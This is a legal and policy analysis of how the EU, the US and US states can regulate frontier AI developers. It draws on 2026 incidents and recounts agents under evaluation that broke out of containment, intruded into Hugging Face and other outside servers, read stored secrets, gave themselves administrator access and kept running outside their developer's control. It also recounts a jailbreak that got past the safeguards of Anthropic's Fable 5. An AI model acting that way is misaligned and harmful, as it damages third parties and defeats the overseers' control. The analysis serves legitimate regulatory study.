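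Article 2 also contains two research exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers, the exemption for research puts the labs' tests outside the Act. OpenAI's description of the internal model fits this reading. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the company says the model was not meant for public use and that only a few staff used it, for internal research.

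Andrš (2026) supports the opposite reading in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had examined the question in a December 2025 memorandum, before any of the intrusions. He sets out four ways to read the Act's scope clause as covering internal use, then checks them against the research exemptions.

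The Act's scope clause applies to companies that sell an AI system or put one into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. The clause covers systems, not models, but under the preamble a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that the provider sells or puts into service. But the preamble exempts "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

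Whether an internal research model fits that exception depends on what the company does with it. If staff only study it, the exception probably applies. If the model writes code for the company's next commercial model or helps to train it, one could argue that it is essential to the product. Andrš thinks coverage matters most when AI systems create new versions of themselves, since that often happens inside a company before any release.

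This route requires the company to use the system in the EU, and an evaluation that American staff run on computers outside Europe does not obviously qualify. The answer might change if an engineer in a Dublin office used the same model, even though the danger to Hugging Face would be the same. The rule about output intended for use in the EU does not help much either, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to run commands on anyone else's servers.

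Supporters of coverage can also read the research exemptions narrowly. They can argue that a company that tests models to decide what safeguards its products need is not testing them solely for science. They can also argue that the exemption for testing excludes tests in real-world conditions, and that the agents acted on real companies' systems. This second argument is weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape from a laboratory test is hard to describe that way. Even if neither exemption applied, the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the internal model on the market or put it into service in the EU.

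The law can more easily cover models that are being prepared for release. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* summarises an argument that the Act applies to a model's whole life, including its early training, if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. The argument was about Anthropic's Mythos, but it would also apply to one of the models that OpenAI was testing in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, gave itself administrator access to one of the company's systems.

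The Commission may not need to settle the status of the internal model to act on the Hugging Face breach. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The simplest basis for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol's agents took part in the intrusion, provided that OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market by July. If the internal model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same damage, but the duty to report would have been in doubt.

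The Commission could also rely on the duty to secure models on the market and the infrastructure they run on. The agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If that infrastructure also protected the weights of models on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the failure to contain the internal model as a security failure affecting those models. OpenAI's main defence would be its statement that the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked.

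On the text alone, the case for excluding the internal model is stronger. But excluding it is hard to defend as policy, because a company runs its most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do.

### What OpenAI reported, and when

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed sets deadlines for these reports,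 counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It traced the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, so the five-day reporting deadline would have expired on 25 July. By 3 August the Commission was in talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

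A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident by 18 September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the word "serious" fairly narrowly.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU about the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed a filing but would not give its date. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office about the wiki. Both outlets had covered the Commission's warning that month that incident reports are not a box-ticking exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the filing concerned.

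No deadline clearly applies to the wiki anyway. The agents acted against their developer's wishes for two months, but they stole nothing and did no damage that would meet the definition. A regulator might want to know about such an incident more than about many small data thefts, because it shows that the company had lost track of what its agents were doing. Outside researchers found the wiki, and The Next Web points out that a duty beginning when the developer notices a problem has no effect until then. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

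### The Commission's questions

Virkkunen said the Commission left some developers out of its first requests in August because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents on the intrusions, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October.

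On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The panel met again on 23 November, and by early December the Commission had not opened a formal case.

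The question about effects on the EU is notable because the Act does not require such effects. If a model is not on sale, an intrusion into a European server would give the EU a ground for jurisdiction that other countries recognise, but the Commission would still need an applicable provision of the Act. The questions may also help the Commission find out whether it has jurisdiction, as the duty to notify a merger did in *Gencor*.

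The Commission can fine a company just for giving incomplete information. OpenAI or Anthropic could still object that a request about internal models exceeds the Commission's powers, but each would be challenging a regulator that can restrict its other models, and so far both have had more to gain from answering.

Other governments have mostly asked for reports without a comparable statute. In October a US government task force on superintelligence told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In Britain a House of Commons committee invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a hearing on 13 October and listed mandatory incident reporting among its possible questions (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

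### Computer-crime law

Laws against hacking apply whether or not anyone sells the tool. They protect the computer that the attacker enters, so the country where that computer is located can normally prosecute. About eighty countries, including the United States, France and Germany, have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to make illegal access a crime and to claim jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory.

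Some countries claim wider jurisdiction. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so the United States could prosecute over the servers in all four regions if they met that condition. French law treats a crime committed over an electronic network as committed in France if the victim is a company that has its seat there. That could cover Hugging Face's Paris subsidiary, though not its American parent. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI has offices and customers in Europe, so a French court could collect a fine from it.

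Criminal law is hard to apply to these intrusions because the relevant crimes require intent. Huxiu's commentary notes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But an AI model is not a person in law, and the convention only requires members to punish intentional access. It makes companies liable for crimes that a human being commits for their benefit, including when poor supervision made the crime possible, but a human being must still have committed the crime. American law punishes reckless damage to a computer, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed it without permission.

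Prosecutors would therefore look for an employee who knew the agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue. An internal team at OpenAI saw in late May that models under test were getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. These facts suggest carelessness, but they do not show that anyone knew the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. The case would be much stronger against a company that saw an intrusion under way and kept the test running to get the results.

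Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement agencies in July, before it knew who was responsible. No criminal charges over any of the intrusions had become public by early December. American states have taken the most visible steps. Fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. Neither step means a state will sue.

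### Claims for damages

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses, such as the cost of rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and hiring investigators. The warnings in May and June would help its case, as would the UN panel's finding that the immediate lesson of the breach was a neglect of basic cybersecurity practices, and OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI could argue that flaws in Hugging Face's security contributed. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

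The computer-crime statute would be less useful. It lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000, but they must prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would. It also rules out claims for negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would allege.

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so Hugging Face could sue without a dispute over jurisdiction. A foreign victim could choose between its own courts and the developer's, like the hospital in E. A judgment from its own courts would be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against a company like Clearview, because OpenAI has assets in several countries.

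The EU's new rules on defective products would not fill the gap. From 9 December 2026 they make producers of software, including AI, liable without proof of carelessness, but only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. The rules also cover only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so a model that stays in the laboratory raises much the same problem as under the AI Act.

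Hugging Face has not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable and, according to Huxiu, worked with the company to repair the damage. An AI platform has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer, and it may prefer a settlement or partnership to years in court. The owner of a dormant wiki has little loss to claim. Relying on damages claims can therefore leave serious carelessness unpunished, even when a court would have jurisdiction and the developer could pay.

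A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and published a detailed account of the attack, but it could not tell which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that discovers a leak of its personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours, so the victim may have to report before it knows the cause. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law forcing developers to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The hospital in E would need records like these to bring any claim, and a country with power over the developer would have to require them.

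## The US order against Anthropic: what a developer's home country can do

A developer's home country can order the developer to hand over records and can make it withdraw a model worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

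### From release to recall

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

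Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards, for Fable 5. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's account.

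Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order in a letter. He cited export control laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

Geoblocking could not satisfy this order, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as an Indian student in Texas. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. It also had no margin for error, which the French judge had allowed Yahoo!, because each foreign user it failed to block could have been a breach of export control law.

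On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

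Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for future releases and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but stopped more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide with the new classifier, so the American order changed the safeguards for users outside the US too.

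### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for that evaluation.

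Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, every model could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Several less capable models, among them Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government did it across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

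Anthropic's account is more detailed, though the company had an obvious interest in the outcome. If it is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used other models. But the government had a stronger argument than the flaws Amazon found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and one gap might have led to others. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of those abilities.

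The government's motives were also in doubt. Earlier that year, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

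### Whether using a model is an export

BIS runs American controls on exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Companies can usually tell from public rules whether they need a licence. BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

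Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some factual basis for such a risk, given what the models can reportedly do. But the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions that broadly.

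The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a California chip company may need the same licence to show controlled designs to a Chinese engineer as it would to send them to China.

It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when a programmer in Toronto types a question and gets an answer. How the law applies depends on what the government says was exported.

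| What counts as the export | Whom the control would cover | How well it fits existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them; anyone abroad who gets a copy | Well, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item; Lutnick named no such item |
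| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, given what BIS has said in the past |

An order as broad as Lutnick's depends on the reading in the last row. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that reading a stretch, because the user sees only the answer and never the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The House has passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

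The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work back from the runnable version of a program to its source code, but the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as a deemed export.

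Rozenshtein was more favourable and called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also thought the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

A bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the statute's consultation process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

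Anthropic did not wait for a court to decide whether the order was lawful. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion, an American startup whose developers work in Canada, argued on 23 June that the department had exceeded its powers, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so Legion could use Fable 5 again before any judge had ruled.

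### Why the order worked in hours

The United States had the strongest grounds for regulating Anthropic, territory and nationality, and could enforce its rules at home. Anthropic's headquarters, managers and money are there, so prosecutors would not have needed another country's help. The company also had federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove argues that open hostility with the government could have hindered the sale.

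By comparison, Clearview has ignored European fines since 2022, and TikTok was still contesting a British fine more than three years after the regulator imposed it. Jurisdiction explains only part of the difference, because fines are slow to enforce even at home. An order to stop takes effect as soon as the company obeys, and Lutnick sent his without a hearing or a written explanation. OpenAI also obeyed Italy's emergency order in 2023 without contesting it, but withdrew ChatGPT only from Italy. A developer's home country can act as quickly as Italy did and make its order apply worldwide.

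In the hospital example, one letter from country A could have cut off the attacker in C, but it would also have cut off security staff at the hospital in D if they were using the model to find weaknesses in their own network.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints once a developer has published a model's weights. A foreign developer's open-weight model is even harder to control. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, and Lutnick had no way to recall it. Kimi K3 was, however, much less capable than the strongest closed models at cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a British and American government test in which each model had to break through a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 succeeded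 in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

### Countries that relied on the models

Governments and companies in allied countries lost access to the models when everyone else did. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Britain had no formal role in the decision to withdraw it. Even the US State Department, which manages relations with allies, did not have to approve the letter. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security.

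The Commission could do little else, because market countries mostly have powers to exclude models. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but its AI Act does not let it force a developer to supply one. Even if the EU passed a law requiring developers to keep serving European hospitals, an American order to stop would create a true conflict under *Hartford Fire*, because a developer could not obey both. The developer would probably obey the government that could prosecute its managers at home.

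Washington also restored access to Americans first. From 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A foreign hospital running the same software as an American one therefore had the same flaws but had to wait for the tool that could find them. The EU had faced the same dependence in the spring, when it had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos.

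*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most countries cannot realistically avoid relying on foreign AI by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind these models, and the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The paper recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and share regional computing capacity.

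The home country can break a guarantee in an emergency, when its partner most needs it. No foreign government can take open weights away from an ally, but an attacker can keep using them too.

Foreigners can still benefit from a home country's safety order. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as the government thought, hospitals worldwide were safer while it was offline. But the laws Lutnick cited protect American national security. They would give him little reason to act against a model that mainly endangered people in other countries, and they did not require him to consider how withdrawing Fable 5 would affect foreign hospitals.

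### Release reviews under an unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

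No order to OpenAI has been made public, but the company had just seen Anthropic receive one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this arrangement licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly calls it an involuntary preapproval regime.

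The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain its text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in the autumn the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

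Other countries therefore cannot tell what the United States tests for or what would make it hold a model back. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a European or British regulator's request for early access could create a conflict of laws.

According to Allen, the framework also covers only models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, it leaves out the models that most need review before release, because no government can withdraw them afterwards.

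Anthropic's promises in June look much like the EU AI Act's duties. The company offered government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department got these commitments in eighteen days, while the EU had spent years legislating for similar ones. But the EU's duties are published and apply to every developer that sells in Europe, while Anthropic's promises bind one company and are backed by Lutnick's ability to send another letter. A later administration could stop asking for the tests without repealing anything.

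Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, court review and a congressional power to override the president. Those checks would make an arbitrary shutdown less likely, but none would give foreign governments a say.

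### American chips in foreign data centres

The June order had worldwide effect because it applied to an American company. The US government also claims control over advanced AI chips, even after they have left the country. Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in places such as Malaysia. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). This is consistent with the treasury secretary's public criticism that month of the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips.

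Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centres are counted together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites.

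The restriction also applies after a chip has been sold or resold. It covers a data centre in Kuala Lumpur that changes its customers years after buying the chips, and chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own product. Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

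The November rule is more legally careful than the June letter, in which Lutnick had to treat remote use of a model as an export. The rule applies the licence requirement to chips, which are actually shipped or transferred, and makes the planned remote use a reason to require a licence. It also formally removed the control list's entry for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. To restrict another model, the department may have to rely on a private letter again.

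The chip rule is the more ambitious of the two under international law. When a Malaysian company serves a Chinese customer in Malaysia, both companies and the location are foreign to the United States, and the American origin of goods is not among the six grounds for jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth). The United States would have to rely on the protective principle or on effects on its own security. In practice it does not need other countries to accept either argument, because a data centre that ignores the rule may get no more chips.

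The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company can therefore need a licence where an American competitor in the same city does not.

BIS says the rule protects sensitive American technology, and the rule does not require anyone to test models or guard their weights. It could still affect safety in other countries, since a Chinese developer with less computing power may take longer to train its next open-weight model. The United States could also use the same mechanism for safety, for example by supplying chips only to data centres that check what their largest customers are training. That would put conditions on developers the United States could not order directly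 by letter, although a developer using Chinese chips in China would be largely unaffected.

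## California and New York: rules made by parts of a country

The order against Anthropic came from the federal government, but US states can also regulate companies that operate within their borders. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. California passed one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state has much the same power over them as country A has over the developer in the hospital example.

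A US state has less power to regulate than a country does, because federal courts can strike down its laws for interfering with trade between the states, and Congress can override them.

### What the three laws require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

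California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce that risk. The framework must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. California does not set an acceptable level of risk, and SB 53 gives it no power to block or recall a model, but the law does require companies to follow their own frameworks.

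The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not require the victims to be in California. A developer therefore has to consider deaths in country E as well as in Los Angeles, although it has no customers in E and E has no say in the law.

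SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer's framework must address risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models.

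New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The rewritten text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53 word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new state office, DIGIT, and share its running costs. Registration is already open, and DIGIT can add reporting requirements without new legislation. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

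Illinois's governor signed a third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It copies the same definitions and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary.

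In all three states only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### How far one state's law can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism, such as a tax on milk from a neighboring state. Opponents of state AI laws rely on two broader versions. Under the first, a state may not control business conduct beyond its borders. Under the second, even a law that doesn't favor local businesses is invalid if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

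The U.S. Supreme Court considered both in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state raises almost none of it, so the law mainly affected farms in states such as Iowa and North Carolina. Two farming associations sued. They admitted that Proposition 12 did not favor Californian farmers, but argued that it was invalid because in practice it controlled how farmers in other states raised their animals.

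All nine justices rejected a general rule against laws with such effects. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the older cases the farmers cited involved states favouring their own businesses or consumers, for example by tying local liquor prices to prices elsewhere. He added that many ordinary state laws, including income taxes and environmental rules, influence what people do in other states.

The farmers lost on the second argument by five votes to four. Gorsuch and two others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The four dissenters would have let that part of the case continue.

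Opponents of state AI laws can find some hope in the votes on each issue. Six justices kept the balancing test for laws that do not discriminate, and a different group of five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. A company might therefore win if it could prove that a state AI law imposes a heavy burden and has little safety benefit.

### Whether training is different

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that states may regulate how people use AI within their borders but should leave the training of models to Congress. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so a California rule about training also determines what people in Texas can use, even though they cannot vote for California's legislators. The argument resembles the self-determination objection to extraterritorial law.

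Pork is similar. Processors cut up each pig and sell the parts in many states, so the farmers said they would have to raise nearly all their pigs to California's standard. Chief Justice Roberts, who led the dissenters, took this burden seriously, but he agreed with the majority that effects outside the state did not alone invalidate the law. Frazier's point is therefore a good policy argument for a national rule, but after *Ross* it does not by itself defeat a state law.

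Defenders of the state laws can also point to their local links. New York's Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This is close to Proposition 12, which regulated pork sold in California, and New York also has a claim over work done within its borders. California's claim is even stronger because most of the companies are based there.

SB 53 is more open to legal challenge in one respect, because it has no clause limiting its territory. Read literally, it covers a developer in Texas or Paris that has no staff, servers or customers in California. *Ross* left room for a challenge to a law that directly regulates transactions wholly outside the state by people with no connection to it. A court would probably avoid the problem by interpreting the Act to require a connection to California. The gap matters little in practice at present, since a large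 frontier developer with no Californian customers would be unusual.

The burden is also light. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly makes them keep doing it, whereas farmers had to rebuild barns. Frazier's objection would be stronger against a state that banned training runs above a certain size or dictated what data a company could use. State proposals are moving somewhat in that direction. New York may investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", and California's governor has proposed one, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

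A different line of cases could matter if state laws start to conflict. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A truck could not legally drive in both states without changing its mudguards. Lawyers could make the same argument if one state required a model to have a feature that another state banned.

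The duty to publish also raises a free speech question, because the First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they define and police hate speech. SB 53 requires a factual account of safety procedures, which is less politically charged, but anyone challenging it in court would rely on that ruling.

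### The federal attempt to override the states

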